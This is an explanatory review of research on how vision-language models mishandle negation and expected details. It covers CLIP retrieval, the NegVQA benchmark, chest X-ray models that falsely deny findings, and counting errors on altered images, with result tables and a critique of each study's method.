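Several results from 2026 show that these models already hold much of the information they need to understand negation. Sammani and colleagues had a language model write a negated version of each of 4,000 COCO captions. They then trained a simple classifier to distinguish the original captions from the negated ones using the text encoder's internal vectors. The classifier was at least 99% accurate by the fourth layer in three versions of CLIP. Accuracy was higher in the middle layers than in the last ones, so some of the information may be lost before the final vector.

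The classifier may have learned only to detect the presence of a word like "no", which is much easier than working out what the word applies to. Sammani and colleagues therefore tried using what it had learned. They moved the text encoder's vectors in the direction that the classifier associated with negation:

new h = (1 − α)h + αw‖h‖

In this formula, h is the internal vector, w is the direction (with length one), ‖h‖ is the length of h and α sets how far to move. On 900 short queries, such as one for a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier, this adjustment raised the share of acceptable top results from 44.9% to 54.3%. The version of CLIP trained on millions of negated captions reached 53.1%, so nearly half of the top results were still wrong with either method. With the two smaller judges, the trained version scored slightly higher than the adjustment.

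Other methods handle the negated object separately. Kim and colleagues score the rest of the query as usual, then subtract a penalty if the image appears to contain the unwanted object. They tested this on sets of images, some containing only the wanted object and others containing the unwanted one too. Their measure, mean average precision, is higher when the right images rank above the wrong ones. Nine unmodified models, regardless of size, all scored between 61% and 63% on queries with one wanted and one unwanted object. The penalty raised the score of the largest SigLIP 2 model they tested from 61.5% to 87.1%.

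Pokhrel and colleagues split each caption into what it affirms and what it denies. For "no chair", they measure the evidence for a chair and reverse it, so strong evidence lowers the caption's score. They also compared their results with published results for several other methods. The table shows accuracy on NegBench's COCO multiple-choice questions, grouped by the kind of correct answer, for the smallest version of OpenAI's CLIP or a close relative.

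| Method | Affirmative | Negative | Mixed | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 69.1% | 6.8% | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| Training on negated captions | 73.1% | 33.2% | 54.7% | 54.2% |
| Comparing each word with each image patch | 71.2% | 6.6% | 68.0% | 48.6% |
| Aiming at a region of the space | 77.4% | 71.8% | 50.0% | 66.3% |
| Reversing the evidence, one caption at a time | 76.8% | 68.1% | 65.8% | 70.3% |
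| Reversing the evidence, comparing the options | 76.6% | 84.5% | 75.5% | 78.7% |

The second row covers the training by Alhamoud and colleagues. The third covers the remedy that Kang and colleagues proposed after their proof. This remedy keeps a separate vector for each word and image patch, and it helps with mixed answers but not with purely negative ones. The fourth row covers the method of Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues.

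Reversing the evidence can work only if CLIP's image vectors already contain information about the object. In these cases, the false denial therefore comes from how CLIP scores the caption, not from the image encoder. But the method in the best row depends on the format of the test, because it uses the other options to judge what counts as strong evidence. Its accuracy fell by about 9 to 16 points when there were six or eight options instead of four, though the extra options also made the questions harder. Pokhrel and colleagues also warn that weak evidence for an object doesn't prove that it is absent, because the object may be small or partly hidden.

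### Models that write answers

In VLMs that write text, a language model processes the question, and it was trained on text with far more negation than image captions contain. Alhamoud and colleagues gave their multiple-choice questions to LLaVA, an early VLM of this type, and it clearly outperformed the CLIP models. LLaVA uses a CLIP image encoder, so this result also suggests that the main problem is in how the CLIP models process text.

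Negation still causes errors in these models. For *NegVQA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o negate existing multiple-choice questions about photographs, charts, documents and science problems, turning "Who wrote this book?" into "Who did not write this book?" They kept two options for each question, the original right answer and one wrong answer, and swapped which counted as correct. They checked 100 of the resulting 7,379 questions by hand and found that GPT-4o had negated 97 correctly.

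Twenty models from seven families scored an average of 29.7 percentage points lower on the negated questions than on the original two-option ones. The best model, Qwen2-VL-72B, fell from 92.2% to 72.7%. People scored 89% on a sample of 100 negated questions, and most of their errors were on questions that needed specialist knowledge.

A model that ignores "not" will name the author when asked who did not write the book in an image. Taken literally, that answer denies that the author wrote it. But the model has probably read the cover correctly, so the answer is weak evidence of what it can see.

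Zhang and colleagues also found hints of a U-shaped effect of size. In some families, medium-sized models did worse on the negated questions than small ones, and the largest did better again. Their explanation is that two abilities improve at different times: answering the original question and taking the negation into account. A simple formula shows how this could work. Let a be the model's accuracy on the original questions, and h the share of negated questions on which it takes "not" into account. If the two are independent, its accuracy on negated questions is:

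h × a + (1 − h) × (1 − a)

The second term is there because a model that ignores "not" is marked correct on the negated question whenever it would have got the original question wrong. The numbers below are invented.

| | Original accuracy (a) | Takes "not" into account (h) | Accuracy on negated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 60% | 40% | 48% |
| Medium model | 85% | 40% | 43% |
| Large model | 92% | 80% | 75% |

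If h is below one half, a model that gets better at reading images gets worse at the negated questions. Putting Qwen2-VL-72B's two scores into the formula gives an h of about 77%, which would mean the model ignored the negation in nearly a quarter of the questions. The estimate is rough because the model may also have lost points on badly converted questions.

As with CLIP, a shortage of training examples with negation may be part of the cause. Zhang and colleagues report that only 1.1% of the conversations used to fine-tune LLaVA contain the word "not". But LLaVA's language model had already learned from ordinary text, so this can't explain as much as the shortage of negated captions does for CLIP.

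### Newer models and better prompts

In *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting*, Cai, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested newer open models on NegVQA and wrote 1,000 questions that express negation without words like "no", "not" or "without". Their prompting method reduces a question to a pattern such as "Which X is not Y?" and shows the model three examples of negated questions. The model then writes one sentence of advice for questions of that type, and the method adds that sentence to the prompt for every later question with the same pattern.

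| Model | NegVQA, plain prompt | NegVQA, with advice | Implicit negation, plain prompt | Implicit negation, with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision2-8B | 73.2% | 76.3% | 60.6% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.6% | 75.5% | 50.5% | 67.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 65.1% | 79.1% | 63.8% | 67.2% |
| InternVL3-2B | 61.2% | 67.8% | 57.6% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 51.0% | 54.4% | 46.7% | 56.9% |

The advice helped every model, but it may partly reveal how the test works. For one pattern, the advice was to choose the option that "specifies the incorrect attribute or action", which is a good description of how Zhang and colleagues built their answer key. InternVL3-8B's score also rose, to 76.1%, when it was given advice written for a randomly chosen pattern, so most of its gain didn't depend on matching the advice to the question.

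A fixed rule was less reliable. Cai and colleagues told models to remove the negation, answer the positive question and then choose the other option. This improved the scores of both InternVL3 models on NegVQA, but Qwen3-VL-2B's score fell from 51.0% to 29.8%. A score so far below 50% on two-option questions suggests that the model often answered the positive question but didn't switch to the other option.

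Negation also makes models less accurate on satellite images. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Enhancing Negation Comprehension in Remote Sensing MLLMs*, tested eight models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. Negation lowered accuracy by 8.6% on average for questions such as whether an image shows one thing without another, and by 21.3% for classifying scenes. Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered 80.2% of questions that negated objects but only 60.5% of those that negated states, such as whether a building is flooded.

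*From No to Know* suggests that models might handle negation better with more time to reason, for example by writing out their steps. Han and colleagues tested two models trained to reason about satellite images, and neither did better than the other models. Both are small and specialised, so larger reasoning models could still benefit.

Han and colleagues' remedy is to train a model on a few hundred unlabelled questions to give different answers with and without the negation words, while keeping its answers to the positive version stable. This improved the models they tried. The method suits yes/no questions, where "not" usually reverses the answer, better than counting questions, where an image could show equal numbers of flooded and unflooded buildings.

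Recent models that score captions still have trouble with negation. The largest SigLIP 2 model that Kim and colleagues tested, from 2025, gets 23.9% on NegBench's COCO multiple-choice questions without a remedy, no better than guessing. Models that write answers have improved, and LLaVA-OneVision2-8B now matches the NegVQA score of the much larger Qwen2-VL-72B. GPT-4o, the only closed model that Cai and colleagues tested, got 56.6% on implicit negation with a plain prompt and 64.2% with their method. It dates from 2024, so its scores don't show how well the largest current models understand negation.

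## Why do medical models answer "No consolidation" when the X-ray shows it?

Consolidation is an area of lung where fluid or other material has replaced the air, often because of pneumonia. It usually looks like a white patch on an X-ray. When asked which finding is present, some VLMs answer "No consolidation" even though the X-ray shows the patch. Negated wording in the answer options causes much of this error, but the same models also get many questions wrong when no option is negated.

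### Questions that offer a denial as an answer

In *CXR-ContraBench*, Fang, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked models, "Which of the following findings is present on this chest X-ray study?" Each question has three options: a finding the X-ray shows (such as "Consolidation"), the same finding with "No" in front of it ("No consolidation"), and another finding (such as "Atelectasis", a partly collapsed lung). A model that picks "No consolidation" falsely denies the finding, an error they call a reversal.

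The main test has 235 questions about 82 patient studies from CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. MedGemma is Google's open medical model, LLaVA-Med is a biomedical version of LLaVA, and CheXagent specialises in chest X-rays. The other models are general-purpose.

| Model | Correct | Reversals | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 31.49% | 153 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.21% | 153 | 11 |
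| MedGemma-27B | 51.91% | 105 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 62.55% | 25 | 63 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 56.60% | 27 | 75 |
| LLaVA-Med | 74.04% | 0 | 61 |
| CheXagent | 37.87% | 7 | 139 |

The last column is the 235 minus the correct answers and the reversals. Most of the remaining answers presumably name the other finding, though some may be replies that the scoring software couldn't read.

The reversal rate depended heavily on the finding. MedGemma-4B chose "No consolidation" on every question about consolidation (31, going by the published rates), but it reversed only 11% of the questions about atelectasis. It also reversed every question about pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, though the rates imply there were only two.

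Fang and colleagues repeated the test with 135,754 questions from CheXpert's training data. MedGemma-4B reversed 62.6% of them and Qwen2.5-VL 65.3%, almost the same as before. The small sample therefore doesn't explain the result, but both tests use the same question format, so any flaws in that format affect both.

Despite its zero, LLaVA-Med does sometimes make this error. On 396 questions about a different collection, mostly on the shape of the aorta and windpipe, it wrongly picked a negated option 25 times. MedGemma-4B did so 270 times.

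### Some questions seem to have two right answers

The test's description doesn't make clear whether the other finding is absent from the X-ray, but the number of usable studies suggests that it is usually present. Fang and colleagues built a companion test from the same 200 CheXpert studies. It required one finding that was present and one that was absent, and 132 studies qualified. If the main test had required only one present finding, at least those 132 would have qualified for it too. Only 82 did, which makes sense if each study had to show two findings.

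In that case, a model that answers "Atelectasis" is marked wrong even though its answer is true. If all 63 of GPT-4o's other answers named findings that were present, its accuracy would rise from 62.55% to as much as 89%. CheXagent's would rise from 38% to as much as 97%.

This doesn't affect the reversal counts, because "No consolidation" is false whichever other finding the X-ray shows. But it makes a good score harder to interpret. If both positive options are true, even a model that can't read an X-ray can avoid every false statement by never picking an option that starts with "No". LLaVA-Med may have scored well this way.

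### How much of the error comes from the wording?

To test whether the negated option causes the error, Fang and colleagues replaced the options on 210 of the questions. Each question kept the same correct answer, alongside two findings that were absent from the image, and no option used negated wording. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Model | Accuracy with a negated option | Accuracy with only positive options |
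|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 30.00% | 56.67% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.00% | 46.19% |
| MedGemma-27B | 50.95% | 60.95% |
| GPT-4o | 62.38% | 45.71% |

The first three models improved, so the negated wording does mislead them. But if it were their only problem, they would have scored close to 100% without it. MedGemma-4B had made 139 reversals on these questions. Removing the negated option gave it only 56 more correct answers, and it still got 91 of the 210 wrong.

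GPT-4o did worse without the negated option. Fang and colleagues suggest that it had been using that option to rule out others. The format makes this easy because only the correct finding appears twice, once with "No" and once without. A model could use this pattern to answer without the X-ray, and the positive-only version removes the pattern.

Reversals also occur when the negated option doesn't contain the word "No". MedGemma-4B's reversals rose from 153 to 215 of the 235 questions when the option read "No evidence of" the finding. They rose to 214 with "Clear of" and fell to 124 with "is not present". "No evidence of" is a stock phrase in radiology reports, so its familiarity may make the model more likely to choose it. Qwen2.5-VL's results fit this explanation less well, because it made the most reversals (188) with "is not present".

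The order of the options may also matter. Fang and colleagues shuffled the options only in their companion test, which asks which finding is absent. With shuffling, MedGemma-4B chose the negated option 256 times out of 507, down from 351, so some reversals in the main test could come from a preference for a position in the list. But position can't explain why MedGemma-4B gave reversed answers to every consolidation question and to few about atelectasis.

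Fang and colleagues explain the reversals by splitting the score a model gives each option into two parts:

score(option) = support for the finding + preference for the wording

In their example, consolidation has support of 5.0. The plain wording adds 0.3 and the negated wording adds 1.2, so "Consolidation" scores 5.3 and "No consolidation" scores 6.2, while the other finding scores 3.8. The model therefore identifies the right finding but answers that it is absent.

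They also compared the probabilities of the two wordings. On the reversed questions, MedGemma-4B typically gave the negated option about 120 times the probability of the plain one, and Qwen2.5-VL about 60 times. Some gap in that direction was guaranteed, because the comparison covers only questions on which the models had already chosen the negated option.

Affirmation bias could produce the same pattern, since a model that treats "No consolidation" as "consolidation" would give both options high scores. But strong support for consolidation doesn't show that the model detected it in the X-ray. Two of the three options contain the word, which might be enough to raise the score for consolidation.

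### Telling the model how to answer

Fang and colleagues also tried a chain-of-thought prompt with instructions to work out whether the question was about presence or absence, find the option that named the finding, find the negated option, and then answer. The prompt even included an instruction to avoid the negated option when the question was about presence. The table shows how many times each model chose that option before and after this change.

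| Model | Which finding is present? (235 questions) | Which is absent? CheXpert (507) | Which is absent? OpenI (359) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 153 → 122 | 351 → 282 | 79 → 177 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 153 → 57 | 504 → 368 | 311 → 288 |
| LLaVA-Med | 0 → 0 | 42 → 446 | 4 → 218 |

On questions about presence, the prompt helped Qwen2.5-VL a lot and MedGemma-4B a little. The prompt included the rule for answering correctly, so this is a weak test of reasoning. MedGemma-4B still broke that rule on more than half of the questions.

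With the prompt, LLaVA-Med's accuracy on CheXpert questions about absence fell from 67% to 12%. Most of these errors are not false denials. If an X-ray shows no edema (fluid in the lung), the answer key accepts "Edema" as the absent finding and counts "No edema" as a contradiction, though many people would use "No edema" to mean the same thing. The prompt made LLaVA-Med worse at following the answer format, and the drop is weak evidence of how it read the X-rays. The same applies to GPT-4o's score of 2% on the same questions without the prompt.

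### A repair that never uses the X-ray

Fang and colleagues correct the reversals with a fixed rule that runs after the model has answered. It changes an answer only under four conditions:

1. Exactly one option is negated.
2. The model chose that option.
3. The question clearly asks about presence or absence.
4. Exactly one other option names the same finding without the negation.

The rule then switches to the plain option. This raises accuracy on the main test to 96.60% for MedGemma-4B and 95.32% for Qwen2.5-VL.

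The rule turns every reversal into a correct answer, so MedGemma-4B's 74 correct answers and 153 reversals become 227 correct answers out of 235, or 96.60%. The rule works without the X-ray because a question about which finding is present already implies that one of them is, so "No consolidation" can't be the answer, even for a patient with healthy lungs.

An even simpler program would score 100% by finding the negated option and choosing the other option that names the same finding. MedGemma-4B and Qwen2.5-VL did reach 100% after fine-tuning on 4,000 questions in the same format. Fang and colleagues rightly caution that these models may have learned the format rather than how to recognise findings.

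The rule also can't help a doctor who asks "Is there consolidation?", because that question has no negated option to reject. It made little difference on ReXVQA, a much broader set of chest X-ray questions in which the reversals are rare, though they are common in a format built to provoke them. The rule changed 51 of MedGemma-4B's 30,000 answers and corrected 28 of those, raising accuracy from 80.36% to 80.45%.

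### Missed findings in written reports

Medical VLMs also write whole reports without being given a list of possible answers. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested five report generators on X-rays from 478 emergency patients in Seoul. Every patient had a CT scan on the same day, which radiologists used to establish which findings were present. The table shows how often the reports mentioned a finding that was present. Lung opacity includes consolidation, and a pleural effusion is fluid around the lung.

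| Writer of the report | Lung opacity (257 patients) | Pleural effusion (202) | Pneumothorax (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 60.7% | 43.1% | 7 of 9 |
| AIRead | 77.8% | 68.3% | 7 of 9 |
| MedGemma | 76.7% | 71.8% | 2 of 9 |
| MAIRA-2 | 51.4% | 43.6% | 5 of 9 |
| MedVersa | 39.3% | 48.0% | 4 of 9 |
| Lingshu | 16.3% | 21.3% | 0 of 9 |

Some of the missed findings weren't visible on the X-ray, because a CT scan shows things that an X-ray can't. The radiologists' scores give a rough idea of what can be seen on an X-ray, although Lim and colleagues note that a national doctors' strike may have made the radiologists' reports worse than usual. Lingshu missed far more than the radiologists did. One of its misses was a large pneumothorax in a 26-year-old man, which the other four models reported.

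MedGemma's high scores came with many false positives. It reported lung opacity in 116 of the 221 patients who had none, so it missed little partly because it reported so much. AIRead balanced missed findings and false positives better, but it is a commercial product, and two of the study's senior authors own shares in the company that makes it. Neither took part in the data analysis.

In these figures, a report that leaves out a pneumothorax counts the same as one that states "no pneumothorax", so we can't tell how many misses were false denials.

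Overall ratings can hide omissions too. Radiologists reviewed 135 reports by the model in *CPVB-RG* (2026) and judged 89.6% "overall correct". That figure includes reports with minor omissions, and only 60.7% were completely correct.

In *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) compared ten chest X-ray models with a single fixed report that says everything is normal, which they used for every patient without looking at any images. On MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of hospital X-rays, the fixed report averaged 2.53 clinically significant errors per report. Only three of the ten models did significantly better, and the best of them averaged 2.08. No model correctly reported more than about half of the significant findings.

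Corbière and colleagues recognise false denials when they compare reports. If the radiologist wrote "moderate pulmonary edema" and the model wrote "no pulmonary edema", they record one finding with the wrong status. But in their headline count of missed findings, they combine these cases with omissions.

Their method also assumes that the radiologist's report is complete. If the radiologist left out a significant finding, the method counts an extra error when the model correctly reports it and misses the error when the model leaves it out too.

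Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026), in *RadRef*, avoid this problem by scoring reports against the X-ray. For each of 69 findings, a VLM estimates the probability I that the finding is present. The score for that finding, before weighting, is:

- I − 0.75 if the report says that the finding is present
- 0.25 − I if the report says that it is absent
- 0 if the report doesn't mention it

In one of their examples, the X-ray had an estimated 0.80 probability of showing a pleural effusion, and MAIRA-2 didn't mention one. This omission scored 0, while writing "no pleural effusion" would have scored −0.55, so the method treats a false denial as much worse than an omission.

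The weak point is the VLM that supplies the probabilities. Schwartz and colleagues use MedGemma-27B, which made 105 reversals in the multiple-choice test. They reduce the risk by asking it both whether a finding is present and whether the chest is free of it, combining the two answers, and also using descriptions from a second model. Even so, if MedGemma misses an effusion, it could reward a report that denies it.

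Missed findings are also hard for people to score. When two radiologists compared generated reports with the original ones for omissions, their rankings had a correlation of only 0.39, where 1 means full agreement. The automatic method's correlation was 0.30.

### Do normal reports teach models to deny findings?

Radiologists often list what they have ruled out, so training reports contain many sentences like "no pneumothorax". A model could learn to write such sentences by default. This is a plausible cause of false denials, but the evidence is indirect.

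Training reports also leave out many normal findings. *SemEnrich* (2026) describes a method that adds the missing ones to MIMIC-CXR reports before training. The method added at least one normal statement to 58.8% of the reports, and "no pleural effusion or pneumothorax" to 19.6%. A model trained on the expanded reports wrote more normal statements. This supports the idea that models copy how often radiologists mention normal findings, but it is not evidence that the model's extra statements are false.

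There is better evidence that models learn to omit findings. For *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) had two radiologists re-examine CheXpert images and compared their findings with the original reports. The reports omitted 11% of the pleural effusions, 38% of the cases of atelectasis and 44% of the enlarged hearts. A finding counted as present if either radiologist thought it at least probable, so some of these cases were doubtful. Radiologists may also leave out a finding on purpose, for example when the doctor only wants to know whether a tube is in the right place.

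Kobayashi and colleagues then tested how such gaps affect a model. They took reports that correctly mentioned an effusion or an enlarged heart and removed the mention from 10%, 20% or 30% of them. They trained MedGemma to prefer reports that matched the altered data. The more mentions they removed, the more often the model failed to report findings that were present. Because they changed the training data themselves, the result is good evidence that gaps in reports cause omissions.

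Their remedy treats an unmentioned finding as unknown instead of absent. It estimates the finding's actual frequency and corrects the training signal for cases that the reports probably missed. With this correction, the model still reported about 76% of the findings when 30% of the mentions were removed from the reports. The results on unaltered reports were less certain. The correction didn't help with enlarged hearts, possibly because radiologists don't leave those out at random.

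The same study shows how omissions in reports could lead to false denials. The radiologists found a pleural effusion in 16 of the 81 cases whose CheXpert reports didn't mention one. If training data were prepared by adding "no pleural effusion" to every such report, about a fifth of those statements would be false. A careful method would choose the reports more selectively, but it would need some way to find the effusions they don't mention.

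Training can also stop a model from omitting findings without making it more accurate. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking* (2026) studies a model that fills in a record covering 12 findings. Before training, it left out at least one finding in 59% of its records. After training with a penalty for omissions, it listed all 12 every time. But a model that must report on every finding has more chances to write "no" when the finding is present.

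On the multiple-choice questions, CheXagent, the chest X-ray specialist, made 7 reversals, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL made 153. This is evidence against sentences describing normal findings in training reports being the main cause of denials, because models trained heavily on chest X-rays should then deny the most. However, other differences between the models could hide an effect of those sentences, and picking an option is not the same as writing a report.

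Models that write reports on CT scans often make the opposite error and add findings that the radiologist hadn't reported. Corbière and colleagues found that most of these models made more significant errors than an all-normal report, largely because of the added findings. CT-CHAT reported atelectasis in 57% of the scans where the radiologist had mentioned it and in 49% of those where the radiologist had not. In 86% of its reports on patients with a prostate, Merlin stated that the patient had had a hysterectomy. These models seem to repeat common sentences regardless of the image, including some that describe abnormal findings.

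## Do models deny details that contradict what they expect?

VLMs often answer as if a familiar thing looks normal even when someone has visibly altered it. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five leading models on images of animals with one extra leg, and 94% of the answers gave the normal number. Most of this evidence comes from counting questions, where a wrong number only implies that the extra leg isn't there. Models from 2026 still make such errors, but they seem more prone to the opposite one, reporting an expected part that someone has removed.

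### How an expectation can outweigh the image

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how this could happen:

odds that a feature is present = odds before looking × strength of the visual evidence

The strength of the evidence is how much more likely the model would be to get this visual information if the feature were there than if it weren't. The numbers below are invented.

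| Feature | Odds before looking | Visual evidence | Odds after looking | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog's fifth leg, in plain view | 1 to 1,000 | 100 to 1 for | 1 to 10 | "No" (false denial) |
| A kettle's spout, edited out | 1,000 to 1 | 100 to 1 against | 10 to 1 | "Yes" (fabrication) |

This calculation shows how one cause could produce two opposite errors, though VLMs don't necessarily do anything like it. Expectations are useful when a picture is blurred or something is half hidden, but they cause errors here because the evidence counts for too little. For a person who clearly sees five legs, the evidence is far stronger than 100 to 1, so it hardly matters that five-legged dogs are rare.

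### Five-legged dogs and four-striped shoes

Vo and colleagues built a test of 1,392 images, counting each picture at three sizes. An image generator drew well-known animal species from the side and then added one leg. The researchers kept 91 clear results: 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. Generators also altered logos on cars and shoes, for example by giving an Adidas shoe a fourth stripe. The researchers used code to make the flags, chess positions, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids.

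The table gives averages over five models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five answered every question about a set of unaltered images correctly, so the subjects were familiar to them. The questions about the altered images were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

| Subject | Change | Correct | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One leg added | 2.12% | 94.14% |
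| Logos | A part such as a stripe or ring changed | 6.13% | 92.99% |
| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.26% | 93.45% |
| Chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.25% | 67.92% |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.44% | 43.45% |
| Optical illusions | True answer reversed in half of the images | 50.87% | 49.05% |
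| Average | | 17.05% | 75.70% |

The 75.70% is a share of all answers, not of the errors. The illusion row also distorts it, because half of those images are unaltered and nearly every wrong answer counts as the usual answer. In the six counting tasks alone, the models were right 11.4% of the time and gave the usual answer 80.1% of the time, so about nine in ten of their errors matched the usual answer.

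The extra legs are fairly easy to see. People counted them correctly 93.75% of the time after seeing the altered animals for two seconds, and 50% of the time after only a fifth of a second. Moondream-2B, a very small VLM that counts by marking each item's position, scored 74.36% on the same animals.

GPT-5 answered 30.72% of the questions correctly, more than any of the five earlier models. Nearly all of its advantage came from a few subjects. It was right on 84.72% of the questions about chess pieces but only 4.76% of those about animals.

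### Which of these answers are denials?

A model that answers "four" for a five-legged dog has left out a visible leg but hasn't said that anything is absent. For a flag with a star removed, the usual answer is a fabrication because it counts a star that isn't there. The 75.70% figure includes both kinds of error. Every change in the animal images is an addition, so the usual answer for those images always leaves out something visible.

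Vo and colleagues also asked yes/no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The models were right on all the original images and on 25.11% of the altered ones, where the correct answer was "no". A wrong "yes" comes closer to a denial, since it implies there is no fifth leg. In another test, the models saw the original and altered animals side by side and had to say whether both had the same number of legs. Only 11.76% of the answers were "no", so the rest denied a visible difference.

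But in both tests, "yes" is the wrong answer for the altered images. A model that always answered "yes" would score 100% on the original images and 0% on the altered ones, so some of these errors may come from a general tendency to answer "yes". "Does this dog have a fifth leg?" would be a better question, because a false denial would be a "no" and a tendency to answer "yes" would make that error less likely. The tests don't include that question.

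### Telling models to look again

Instructions to look more carefully made little difference. Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge and answer only from the image raised average accuracy from 17.05% to 18.92%. Asking them to double-check raised it to 19.75%. For the animals, telling them to locate each leg and then count the legs one by one raised accuracy from 2.12% to 2.80%.

Changing the picture had a larger effect. When Vo and colleagues removed the background, accuracy rose to 38.14% and the share of usual answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. When they printed the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above the picture, accuracy fell to 12.56%. Both results suggest that cues about what the picture shows lead models to give the usual answer.

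Another experiment tried to remove the expectation by showing two models examples of normal and altered animals and adding a hint that the animal in question had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.52% to 60.81%. With o4-mini, the share of answers giving the usual number of legs fell from 97.25% to 13.04%, but accuracy rose only from 0.18% to 8.30%. Nearly four in five of its answers were now wrong in some other way. Apparently, o4-mini also couldn't count the legs reliably, even when told that the number was unusual, and the expectation had hidden this problem.

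Giving a model a closer view of the detail doesn't always help either. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave models crops and enlarged views of the altered region, which helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 but had weak or negative effects on several open models. The prompts mention what is normal before asking the question, so the test measures how well models resist a stated expectation as well as their own.

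### Illusions with a new answer

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two circles are the same size, but people see them as different because one has large circles around it and the other has small ones. A VLM can give the textbook answer, "the same", without comparing the two circles. If someone enlarges one of the two until they clearly differ, a VLM that still answers "the same" is denying a visible difference.

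In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) made such changes to 27 classic illusions and tested 15 models. They asked each question both ways ("Are they the same?" and "Are they different?") and gave credit only if both answers were right. They also made control images without the elements that create the illusion, such as the surrounding circles.

| Model | Original illusion | Changed illusion | Original control | Changed control |
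|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.72% | 4.45% | 96.55% | 52.24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.52% | 20.90% | 92.07% | 50.17% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93% | 27.55% | 88.97% | 49.17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.52% | 50.66% | 83.79% | 61.55% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.17% | 17.83% | 91.72% | 23.83% |

GPT-5's results are hard to explain by a bias towards answering "yes". A model that always answered "yes" would get one question in every pair wrong, including on the original illusions, where GPT-5 did very well.

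The controls separate memory from poor eyesight. GPT-5 got about half of the changed controls right but almost none of the changed illusions, so the familiar pattern itself must do much of the damage. Qwen2.5-VL-72B did badly on both, which suggests that it often couldn't see the difference in the first place. To compare models, the researchers divide the drop in accuracy on the illusions by the drop on the controls:

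R = (original illusion − changed illusion) / (original control − changed control)

This ratio is 1.97 for GPT-5 (87.27 / 44.31) and 0.70 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The paper treats values well above 1 as a sign that memory overrides vision. A low value is harder to interpret, because a model's accuracy can't fall much if it already does poorly on the original illusions.

Sun, Li and colleagues also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. This instruction raised GPT-5's accuracy on size illusions by 64 points for the changed images and lowered it by 84 points for the originals. They conclude that GPT-5 can see the change once it stops relying on memory. But a model that switched its answer from "the same" to "different" for nearly every picture would produce the same result.

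### Is the model blind to the detail, or does it choose the wrong answer?

One way to approach this without opening up the model is to ask the same question many times. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) describes such a test with three models and images that contradict common sense. It measures how often at least one of k answers is correct, and how often all k give the usual answer. If p of n sampled answers are the usual one, the second measure for that image is:

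C(p, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. Going from one answer to eight raised the first measure by 15 to 22 points and lowered the second by 14 to 18. The paper concludes that the models had the correct visual evidence but their expectations suppressed it.

These changes only weakly support that conclusion, because more attempts can only improve both measures. If eight of ten answers are the usual one, the second measure falls from 80% with one answer to 62% with two, even if the model ignores the image and answers at random. The evidence would be stronger if the unusual answer came up more often for altered images than for ordinary ones.

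Asking the same question repeatedly also doesn't always produce the right answer. When Vo and colleagues ran their test five times on o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7, at least one of the five answers was right on only 26.55% of the questions. The models gave their most common answer 93% of the time.

Another approach is to keep the image fixed and weaken the expectation. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) gives an example in which a girl smells a mushroom that a woman is holding "up to her ___". Qwen2.5-7B gives "nose" a probability of 99.8% from the words alone, and it also answers "nose" with the image. Changing the phrase to "in front of her ___" lowers that probability to 14.8%, and the answer becomes "face". Because the image is the same, the wording must have changed the answer. This is good evidence that expectations from text can decide an answer, but the example is one of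 ten selected cases, which don't show how often this happens.

### Newer models and altered counts

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 554 pairs of generated images. The two images in each pair differ in the number of one part. For example, a rabbit has two ears in one image and four in the other. People chose the right number for 97.5% of the altered images. With their reasoning modes switched off, the models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones.

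Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary images, at 96.9%, but got 47.5% on the altered ones. The open model Gemma-4-31B scored highest on the altered images, at 64.6%. Across all models, 39.1% of answers on altered images gave the usual number, and these answers made up 77% of the errors.

Models gave the usual number more often when the edit had removed parts (64% to 67% of the time) than when it had added them (22% to 36%). Fabrication, such as counting a missing leg, was therefore roughly twice as common or more than leaving out an extra part, which is at most an implied denial. Adding several parts at once may also make the picture look so strange that models are less likely to give the usual answer.

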